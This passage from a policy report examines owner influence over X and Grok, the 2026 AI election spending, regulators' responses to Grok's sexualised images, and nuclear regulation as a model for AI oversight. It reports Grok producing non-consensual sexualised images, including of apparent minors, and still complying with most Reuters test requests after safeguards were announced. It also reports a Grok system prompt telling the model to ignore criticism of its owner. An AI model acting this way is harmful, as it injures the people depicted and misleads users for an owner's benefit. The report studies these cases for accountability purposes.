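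Right-leaning accounts also gained from the algorithm in those feeds. The gain disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and the account's type of verification. This suggests that the algorithm favored provocative posts and accounts Musk engaged with, rather than conservative opinions themselves, although the analysis is correlational. If this interpretation is right, Musk can affect the politics of the feed by choosing whom to reply to.

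Later studies also found a tilt but could not identify its cause. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from mid-July 2024, when he endorsed Trump. But the endorsement came on the day a gunman shot Trump, when many people were looking for political news. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X after the 2024 election, each controlled by an AI agent with a fixed political personality. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts but not left-leaning ones.

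X's delays on links to certain websites are easier to interpret, because an algorithm that only predicts what users will click on would not cause them. In August 2023 The Washington Post found that X was delaying links to several sites Musk had criticised, including The New York Times, by about five seconds. X lifted the delay on some of them within hours of the report.

### What xAI has told Grok

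Grok's behaviour is sometimes easier to trace to its owner, because xAI partly controls it through a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without permission, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its prompts.

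Musk has also intervened openly. In July 2025 he apologised for Grok's "idiotic" answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times later found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions, although some answers on social issues moved left. Throughout this period, Grok's prompt, as reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed it to answer loaded political questions from a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

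More recent changes are harder to interpret. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The older model tended to agree with both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one agreed only with conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 on a scale with 5 as the midpoint, so comparing averages alone would have missed most of the change. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change. He also found that Claude took a position on abortion 35% of the time for strongly conservative users, but 5% of the time or less for others.

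*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model from Elon Musk's xAI, with those on Wikipedia. About nine in ten Republican biographies leaned further right than on Wikipedia, but so did about half of the Democratic ones, and those of the most liberal politicians leaned further left. An owner trying to win elections would presumably help the candidates he pays for, but Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 got no significant extra help. The model may simply write about politicians the way their supporters do.

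### What happened when Sinclair bought the station

Research on older media separates the owner's influence from the audience's more clearly. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which the Smith family controls through ten-vote shares, bought a group of American local television stations in 2017. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, compared those stations' news programmes with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. It reported that under Sinclair the stations gave more time to national politics and less to local politics, and that their coverage moved to the right. The stations also lost a few viewers, so Sinclair was probably not just giving audiences what they wanted.

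Matthew Levendusky, another political scientist, later found that people in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for Democratic presidential candidates. But in 2010 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the slant of American daily newspapers mostly followed their readers' politics, and that ownership explained little of it.

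Sinclair provides the strongest evidence that an owner can deliberately change what the public hears and that this can affect elections. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for X, because there is no second version of X in the same market under a different owner.

### Pressure on legislators

Owners can also pressure legislators directly. On December 18, 2024, Musk posted more than 100 times against a bipartisan bill to keep the US government funded, and threatened the careers of members who voted for it. House leaders dropped the bill that day. Trump also opposed it, so Musk was not solely responsible. Democrats complained that the replacement left out limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI, that could have affected Musk's car company, Tesla.

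In May 2023, Google used its search page to oppose a Brazilian bill that would have made platforms more responsible for harmful content. With the lower house about to vote, Google linked from the page to an article attacking the bill. It removed the link after the government threatened a fine of a million reais an hour. The house still postponed the vote and the bill stalled, though it also had many other opponents.

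The same tactic failed for TikTok. In March 2024 it urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese parent company to sell it. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the bill became law the following month. All three campaigns were open, which gave legislators a chance to object. A company that quietly adjusted its feed would avoid that risk, but it would lose the chance to publicly intimidate particular politicians.

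### Lobbying and election money

AI companies more often use ordinary lobbying. According to federal disclosures for 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Lobbying may have weakened New York's RAISE Act, a safety law. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the legislature passed a bill requiring developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the final law mostly requires disclosure.

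An industry political network, Leading the Future, then spent $8 million opposing the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reports that Meta had launched its own political committee, partly to counter state AI regulation.

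But the side that spent more on Bores's race lost it. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that its political committee had raised, so the AI industry was paying for both campaigns. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the November results were also mixed.

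| Who spent | What they wanted | Amount in 2026 campaigns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules on AI | At least $54 million | At least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won |
| Public First | Stricter rules on AI | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Elon Musk | Mainly Republican victories | More than $445 million | Lost the Texas Senate race, his largest |

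Leading the Future's record looks impressive because many of its candidates held safe seats. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future did support a vulnerable Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. It also spent over $2 million supporting Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. After the Bores race, protests by OpenAI's employees led Brockman to abandon a second $25 million donation.

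The defeat of Musk's candidate in Texas is a harder test of an owner's power, because Musk had both the money and the platform. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that he spent $205 million there on the Republican Ken Paxton, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Nobody knows how Paxton would have done without him, and it was a terrible year for Republicans. Wealthy donors did better in California, where opponents of a tax on billionaires, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, outspent its supporters 250 to 1. The measure appeared headed for defeat on election night.

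### What the voters said

Owners' influence did not stop the public from turning against the industry. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split this into 23% crucial and 33% major. NDTV Profit adds that two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

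Much of this anger was about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. People who fear higher electricity bills may have no opinion about testing frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

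In a September 2025 poll, Gallup asked American adults more directly about regulation. Gold reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. The question did not mention any particular law, and people often support a general principle more readily than the bill that would apply it.

Public support for AI safety rules may not be enough to produce them, because blocking a federal bill is easier than passing one. NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers can help a group like Leading the Future stop a bill or win concessions. An owner who can't change the public's mind may still get what he wants this way, even if he doesn't have a social network.

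### Would anyone notice suppressed safety news?

Most worryingly, an owner could hide news of an accident at his own AI company. Outsiders could check for this by comparing views of similar posts. Suppose posts about a Grok failure get 40% fewer views on X than similar posts about a ChatGPT failure, but only 10% fewer on networks Musk does not own. If the 10% gap reflects lower interest in the Grok failure, then posts about it get about a third fewer views on X than interest alone would predict (1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.9). That would be suspicious, but X's users might simply like Musk more than other people do.

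Proof would have to come from inside the company, such as a message ordering staff to demote the story or a dated change to the ranking settings, along with logs that show the affected posts losing reach immediately afterwards. X has published about 615,000 lines of its recommendation code, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 13 places where the working system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The parts that filter and rank posts, which now use labels from Grok, are among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

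No public record appears to show an owner suppressing news about AI safety, but none of the studies of X described above looked for it. The closest related case is the instruction for Grok to ignore certain criticism of Musk, because it was in writing and protected the owner. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Zuckerberg had approved a project to show Facebook users positive stories about the company. Facebook replied that the project was a small test with clearly labelled posts and did not change how the feed ranked anything else. In April 2024 Facebook blocked links to the Kansas Reflector, a news site, after it published a column criticising Facebook. Meta apologised and blamed a security error, but outsiders cannot verify that explanation without the company's internal records.

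Bad news about AI still reaches the public, as it did with Grok's sexualised images and Meta's break-in. An owner would find it hard to hide stories that big, but much easier to hide a smaller one, such as a researcher's warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

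## Can governments make a company comply when it owns both the AI and the platform?

Anyone on X could see Grok's sexualised images, so no government could claim to be unaware of them. Elon Musk's company built the model that made the images and owned the network where they spread, and nobody inside the company could overrule him about either. In *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, Jahangir (2026) counted official action in at least eight countries before the end of January 2026. The company restricted the tool within weeks, but neither Britain nor the European Union had finished investigating by December.

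### How many images Grok made

xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, summarises. Grok answers in public on X. Someone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath.

AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1 and used Google's Gemini model to classify the pictures. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the pictures showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Because minimal attire can mean an ordinary swimsuit and the ages were Gemini's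 estimates, the study is better evidence of what people used Grok for than of how many images broke the law.

The best-known estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. The figure for children therefore rests on about 100 sampled images, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not check whether each image began as a photograph of a real person, or whether that person had agreed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which is a stronger claim than the count supports.

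X had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research (a judge dismissed the case), so the group is not a neutral source. But The New York Times, counting independently with a narrower definition, estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

### Safeguards, warnings and the company's defence

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI deliberately left out safeguards to attract users to a chatbot that was behind its competitors. According to his lawsuit, most major developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images, while xAI advertised a "spicy mode". Jones also quotes Grok's published system prompt, in which xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. The prompt is firmer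 evidence than the claims about motive because anyone can check its wording.

New Mexico makes the more serious allegation that xAI knew about the problem. Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) summarises the state's claim that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce such material, sometimes without anyone asking for it. Managers allegedly dismissed the warnings, then tried to make an updated model more likely to produce sexual content. If the state can prove this, the case will provide a much closer parallel, at a frontier AI developer, to Mark Zuckerberg's decision on Instagram filters.

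No court has ruled on any of these claims. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon suits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent confirmation. One of those reports, from The Washington Post, is the source for Vergnolle's statement that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that explicit images of real people made without their consent also have no place on X or in Grok. It says that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police. In January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That is a narrower denial than it sounds, because an image of a child in a transparent bikini would not count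 as naked but could still be illegal.

### What each government did

| Government | First formal steps | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Order to X, January 2, 2026 | Information technology law, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts if they meet certain duties | X blocked over 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, which officials found insufficient |
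| Britain | Demand for an explanation, January 5; investigation, January 12 | Online Safety Act | Still open |
| European Union | Order to keep documents, January 8; investigation, January 26 | Digital Services Act | Still open |
| Indonesia | Block on Grok, January 10 | Rules on the registration and content of online services | Conditional return on February 1 |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok, January 11 | Communications law | Access restored on January 23 after new safety measures |
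| California | Investigation, January 14 | State law, including rules on deepfake pornography | No public result by late November |
| Canada | Wider privacy investigation, January 15 | Federal privacy law, which requires valid consent for using personal data | The privacy commissioner can recommend changes but not impose fines |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, November 23 | Consumer protection law | Pending |
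| New Mexico | Lawsuit, December 1 | Unfair Practices Act and other claims | Pending |

On January 9, the company limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which, according to Virginia's lawsuit, "simply made that generation profitable". *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reported that the company restricted image editing for everyone late on January 14. Grok was no longer supposed to put real people into revealing clothes on X. The company also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal.

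The announced safeguards often failed when Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month. The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. The reporters mostly just asked for the images, which weakens the defence that clever abusers had found a way round Grok's protections.

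Britain's regulator, Ofcom, started quickly and then slowed down. It gave X four days to explain itself, received an answer on time and opened a formal investigation three days later (Ofcom, 2026). By October, it had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had set aside for the time being the part of the case about children's access to pornography, because X had fixed the fault.

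Musk owned both Grok and X, and his decision to build Grok into X gave Ofcom, the British regulator, more authority over the AI than it would have had if he had kept the two apart. The Online Safety Act covers X because users share content there, but Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app, where a user deals only with the chatbot. This limit left a gap, because a user could make the image in the app and post it somewhere else.

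The boundary between Grok and X also matters under the EU's Digital Services Act. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also raises the question of whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's new functions, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact. If X did not, it was in breach as soon as it deployed them, before anyone used them to make images.

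Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not X. Indonesia's communications ministry then summoned X's representatives. Jahangir reports that the ministry made Grok's return depend on better moderation and formal registration as an online service. Brazil instead gave xAI 30 days to stop the fake images or face legal consequences.

American states other than California were the last to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop, but Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, had seen no update from him by late November. Bonta's office took less than four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the time such cases take does not fully explain the delay on Grok.

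Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. New Mexico wants $5,000, a permanent injunction and the profits, according to News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), whose headline drops the word "New". How a judge counts violations will matter more than the rate. New Mexico's complaint, as Vikram (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, quotes it, refers to "dozens" of images of the state's residents. Suppose there were 50:

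- one violation per image: 50 × $5,000 = $250,000
- one violation for each of 50,000 users whom the company misled: 50,000 × $5,000 = $250 million

SpaceX could ignore the smaller sum, though New Mexico has also named Musk personally.

### Europe's fine and Washington's reply

On December 5, 2025, before Grok's editing tool appeared, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches unrelated to Grok, in a case it had opened two years earlier. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists a paid blue checkmark that deceived users, a poor public record of advertisements, and obstruction of researchers who wanted data.

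Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the EU's fine on X lower than expected and noted that the European Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other businesses. The Commission would have a better argument for including that revenue now that SpaceX owns X.

Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU. X accused the Commission of misusing its advertising account to promote the announcement of the fine, and closed the account. This did not affect the Commission, which had stopped buying advertisements on X in 2023, but few regulated companies can retaliate against a regulator's publicity. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio condemned the fine as an attack on free speech and American companies. On December 23 the State Department announced visa bans on five people it accused of promoting censorship.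 They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The pressure did not stop the Commission from opening the Grok investigation a month later, though it is harder to tell whether it has slowed the case. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts three companies fined under the Act by December 2026: X and two Chinese retailers, Temu and AliExpress, which received larger fines than X. Fear of Washington could explain that pattern, but so could the Commission's own explanation that its decisions have to survive in court and that it prefers improvements to penalties. It closed a case against Facebook and Instagram that autumn after Meta made concessions.

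X also eventually proposed measures to correct its violations, and the Commission accepted them on July 15, 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

### Which tools worked fastest?

| Tool | Example | Next known change by the company | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Indonesia, January 10; Malaysia, January 11 | Limits on image editing for all users, January 14 | 3 to 4 days |
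| Order | India, January 2 | Image tools on X for paying users only, January 9 | 7 days |
| Investigation | Britain, January 12 | Limits on image editing for all users, January 14 | 2 days |
| Fine | EU, December 5, 2025 | Corrections that the Commission accepted, July 15, 2026 | 7 months |
| Lawsuit | Virginia and Oregon, November 23 | None yet | Too early to tell |

Speed mattered because each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images, at the average rate in the Center's estimate. But the table doesn't show which tool worked, because five governments acted in the 12 days before the restriction of January 14 and California announced its investigation that same day. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal could have hurt the company far more than losing the Malaysian market.

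The paywall came a day before Indonesia's block, so it cannot have been a response to the blocks, contrary to what Rankin's account implies. The November lawsuits came too late to explain anything that happened in January, though fear of lawsuits might explain some of it. An investigation puts pressure on a company only because it may end in a fine or a ban, so companies would probably stop complying with letters from a regulator that never imposed penalties.

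The fine looks slowest partly because the Commission gave X time to comply. X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. A fine also punishes past conduct, whereas a block continues until the company acts. Still, X released the image editor within weeks of becoming the first company fined under the Act, which suggests that the penalty had not made it cautious about new features.

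Two details suggest that government pressure, and not just bad publicity, was a cause. Malaysia restored access only after X had added safety measures, so complying brought the company a specific benefit. xAI also applied some of its limits only in countries where the images were illegal, which a company worried just about its reputation would have had little reason to do.

X's age checks are the clearest example because no public outcry over the fault added to the regulator's pressure. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could still reach pornography and raised this with X, which changed its settings at once. But the fix was presumably inexpensive, and X didn't have to give up a popular product. Companies may respond quickly to any regulatory tool when they have little to lose by complying.

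Running the same requests on Grok every day from many countries would give better evidence. If Grok had begun refusing in Malaysia a week before it refused in Thailand, where the government had not blocked it, Malaysia's block would be the most likely reason. Messages between executives on January 13 and 14 would be even better evidence, and the Commission's order to preserve documents may have saved them. That order runs to the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

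### Enforce the old law or pass a new one?

Vergnolle argues that Europe already had the law it needed in the Digital Services Act. She sees little hope for harder subjects such as disinformation if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences over child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content. She doubts that adding provisions is a better use of effort than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

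Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that the ban also applies to systems without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It can therefore cover a general chatbot like Grok as well as tools built to make such images. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and victims can complain or go to court themselves.

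Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission lacked the tools to deal with the problem and "perhaps also sufficient determination". He therefore wanted to ban the technology rather than reprimand platforms. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, expects that the ban will at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

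The ban's first days gave Vergnolle's argument some support. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still available when the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. One day is too short to judge any law, but another prohibition would not fix the lack of a regulator.

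Her argument is weaker for tools that are not part of a platform. The Digital Services Act can apply to Grok through X, but it barely applies to an undressing website that hosts no users' posts, or to Grok's own app. The ban covers both. The ban also sets a simpler test. To win under the older Act, the Commission has to show that X inadequately assessed and reduced a "systemic risk", which can lead to a long argument about what would have been adequate. Under the ban, an inspector can begin by asking the system for a forbidden image. People will still disagree about which safeguards count as reasonable, and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, worries that developers of open models who take sensible precautions could still become liable for what strangers do with the models.

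Legislators also moved faster than the investigators. The EU drafted, passed and began to apply the ban in the year of the scandal, while the Grok investigation, which opened in January, had produced no decision. That could mean that enforcement needs the attention, or that legislators should not wait for it. Either way, the ban and the Digital Services Act are more useful together. On the day the ban began, the Commission used the Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and networks. For X, Vergnolle is probably right that the Act already applied and that the ban will depend on some of the same officials.

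### From illegal images to catastrophic risk

The fourth step in the argument against private control was that government cannot compel the owner. That claim is too strong, because Musk held nearly all the votes, owned a social network and had friends in Washington, and his company still changed Grok. How reassuring this is about catastrophic risk depends on features of the Grok case that a more dangerous case might lack.

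Grok posted the images publicly, so researchers could count them. There is no similar public record when a model can help make a biological weapon, or when AI agents inside a laboratory do things their developer hasn't noticed. Governments also agreed that the images were harmful. Sexual images of children are illegal in every country in the table, whereas experts disagree about whether a given model is too dangerous to train.

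The company also lost little by complying. Limiting image editing took away one feature, while halting a training run can waste months of work and leave enormous computing bills. A company that gives way within two weeks on bikini pictures may fight much longer over its next model. Delay also did less damage than it would in a catastrophe. The victims suffered real and sometimes lasting harm in January, but an order on January 14 could still prevent most further harm, whereas an order issued 12 days after the release of a pathogen might prevent very little.

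Some of the Commission's case against X is relevant to frontier safety. It concerns duties to look for risks before launch and report them, and frontier safety laws impose the same kind of duties. If the Commission proves that X skipped the report on Grok's image tools, regulators would have good reason to distrust the company's reports on cyberattacks or weapons. New Mexico's claim about ignored warnings is also relevant, because managers who dismiss testers' warnings about one danger may dismiss them about another.

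National borders are the hardest limit for regulators to overcome. Malaysia could block most of its own people from using Grok, but no foreign regulator can halt a training run in SpaceX's data centres in Tennessee. The US government could, at least if Congress gave it the authority. In June, without any investigation, it made Anthropic cut off customers. It did not act as urgently on Grok. On January 12, 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its own networks.

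## Has utility regulation made dangerous industries safer?

Ofcom and the European Commission opened their cases against X after Grok had made the images, whereas a utility regulator is at work before anything goes wrong. It approves the company's prices, reads its accounts and often sends inspectors. People who want to treat AI as a utility hope that this constant supervision would also make it safer. Nuclear power, gas, electricity, water and aviation have long enough records to test whether supervision improves safety. But regulators in these industries used several tools at once, so price control, the most distinctive of them, might have contributed nothing to a good safety record.

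### How price rules change safety spending

The usual formula for a utility's prices, its costs plus a permitted return on capital, is called rate-of-return regulation. A utility with $400 million of yearly operating costs (including depreciation), $1 billion of capital and a permitted return of 9% may collect:

$400 million + 9% × $1 billion = $490 million

Suppose a gas utility replaces old pipes for $100 million. Customers gradually repay that cost through depreciation, and a permitted return of 9% adds $9 million a year. If investors would have provided the money for 7%, the owners gain $2 million a year from making the pipes safer. If the permitted return were 6%, they would lose $1 million a year and have a reason to keep patching the old pipes.

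The owners would also gain $2 million a year from a $100 million office tower, if the commission let them count it. This temptation to invest too much is the Averch-Johnson effect, named after two economists who described it in 1962. It arises only when the permitted return is higher than investors require, according to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)*. Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) found evidence of it, and *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists three other 1970s studies that did too. But City, University of London's *The Averch-Johnson Effect* notes that a fairly large literature questions whether it matters in practice.

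Under a price cap, by contrast, the regulator fixes prices for several years and the company keeps whatever it saves. Suppose our utility may collect $490 million a year for five years. If it spends $20 million a year less on its pumps, it keeps $100 million, whether it found a more efficient way to run them or stopped maintaining them. The regulator sees lower costs either way and may set the next cap lower because it assumes the company has become more efficient. Neglected pumps might not fail until years later, perhaps under another owner.

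In practice the two systems overlap. Under rate-of-return regulation, the commission also sets prices from forecasts and may not revise them for several years, so a utility can profit in the meantime by collecting money for safety work it doesn't do.

### When reactors left price control

American nuclear power offers the best test of price control. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, kept the same authority over both groups of reactors. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

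Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period, so that a nationwide trend would not distort the result. Safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although the individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised output by about 10 percentage points, so the safety improvement did not come from running the reactors less.

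Hausman thinks that market prices gave owners a stronger reason to avoid breakdowns. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run. A shutdown then costs its owner $480,000 a day (24 hours × 1,000 megawatts × $20), plus repairs. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers may lose much less.

The improvement may be smaller than she estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even by Lei and Tsai's estimates, ending price control did not make reactors more dangerous, which counts against the idea that price control would make AI safer.

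Hausman's caveats matter more for AI than the statistical dispute. Minor events are only a proxy for the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owner's liability is limited. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, since otherwise the owner could keep earning money from it. An owner who expects to close a plant soon might also skip repairs, and an AI developer running out of money could be in a similar position.

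### Licences and inspectors

American reactors needed an operating licence before they could start up, and these licences became much harder to get in the 1970s. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, reports that reviews averaged 21 months for licences granted before a 1971 court ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. He then asked whether the extra scrutiny made any difference once the reactors were running.

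He measured safety by the number of reports that owners had to file about events such as emergency shutdowns, failed safety systems and excessive releases of radiation. The NRC standardised the reporting criteria in 1984, so he could compare 115 reactors from then until 2020. Among reactors of similar age in the same year, those with a 1% longer review had about 0.4% fewer reports. This implies 42% fewer reports for the full increase in review length from 21 to 82 months.

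Longer reviews of construction permits, more objections from state governments and more amendments to safety documents, however, had no clear relationship with later events. Benson suggests that the operating licence mattered because the NRC demanded detailed technical information only at that stage. He does not claim to have shown cause and effect. The utilities that went through the longest reviews may also have been more careful operators.

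Licensing cannot explain the largest improvement in his data. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, although it had received its licence long before. Most of that drop must come from something that happened while the reactors were running, and inspection is an obvious candidate. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the NRC inspected plants more often and required more detailed reports. It also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant.

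A fall in incident reports may not mean a fall in danger, because the owner writes the reports. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, a study of French plants from 2008 to 2015, found that closer monitoring by local bodies made plant managers more likely to declare incidents but had no significant effect on the care they took. A closely monitored plant could therefore report more incidents without being any less safe.

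Regulators can also suspect a danger and delay acting on it. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February 2002. Workers soon discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had heavily influenced the delay.

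In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted for changes that, combined with earlier ones, would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It cited the industry's improved performance and the few problems that inspectors were finding in some areas. This may be a sensible use of staff, but plants that performed well under close inspection might not do as well with less of it.

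### An industry that inspects itself

The utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a shared inspection body that supporters of self-regulation cite as a model for AI. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

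An INPO team, which includes experienced staff from other plants, spends two weeks at a plant watching how people work and reviewing data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The plant's managers must answer each criticism in writing. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO collects data on components, power output and incidents between visits, so that a company can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

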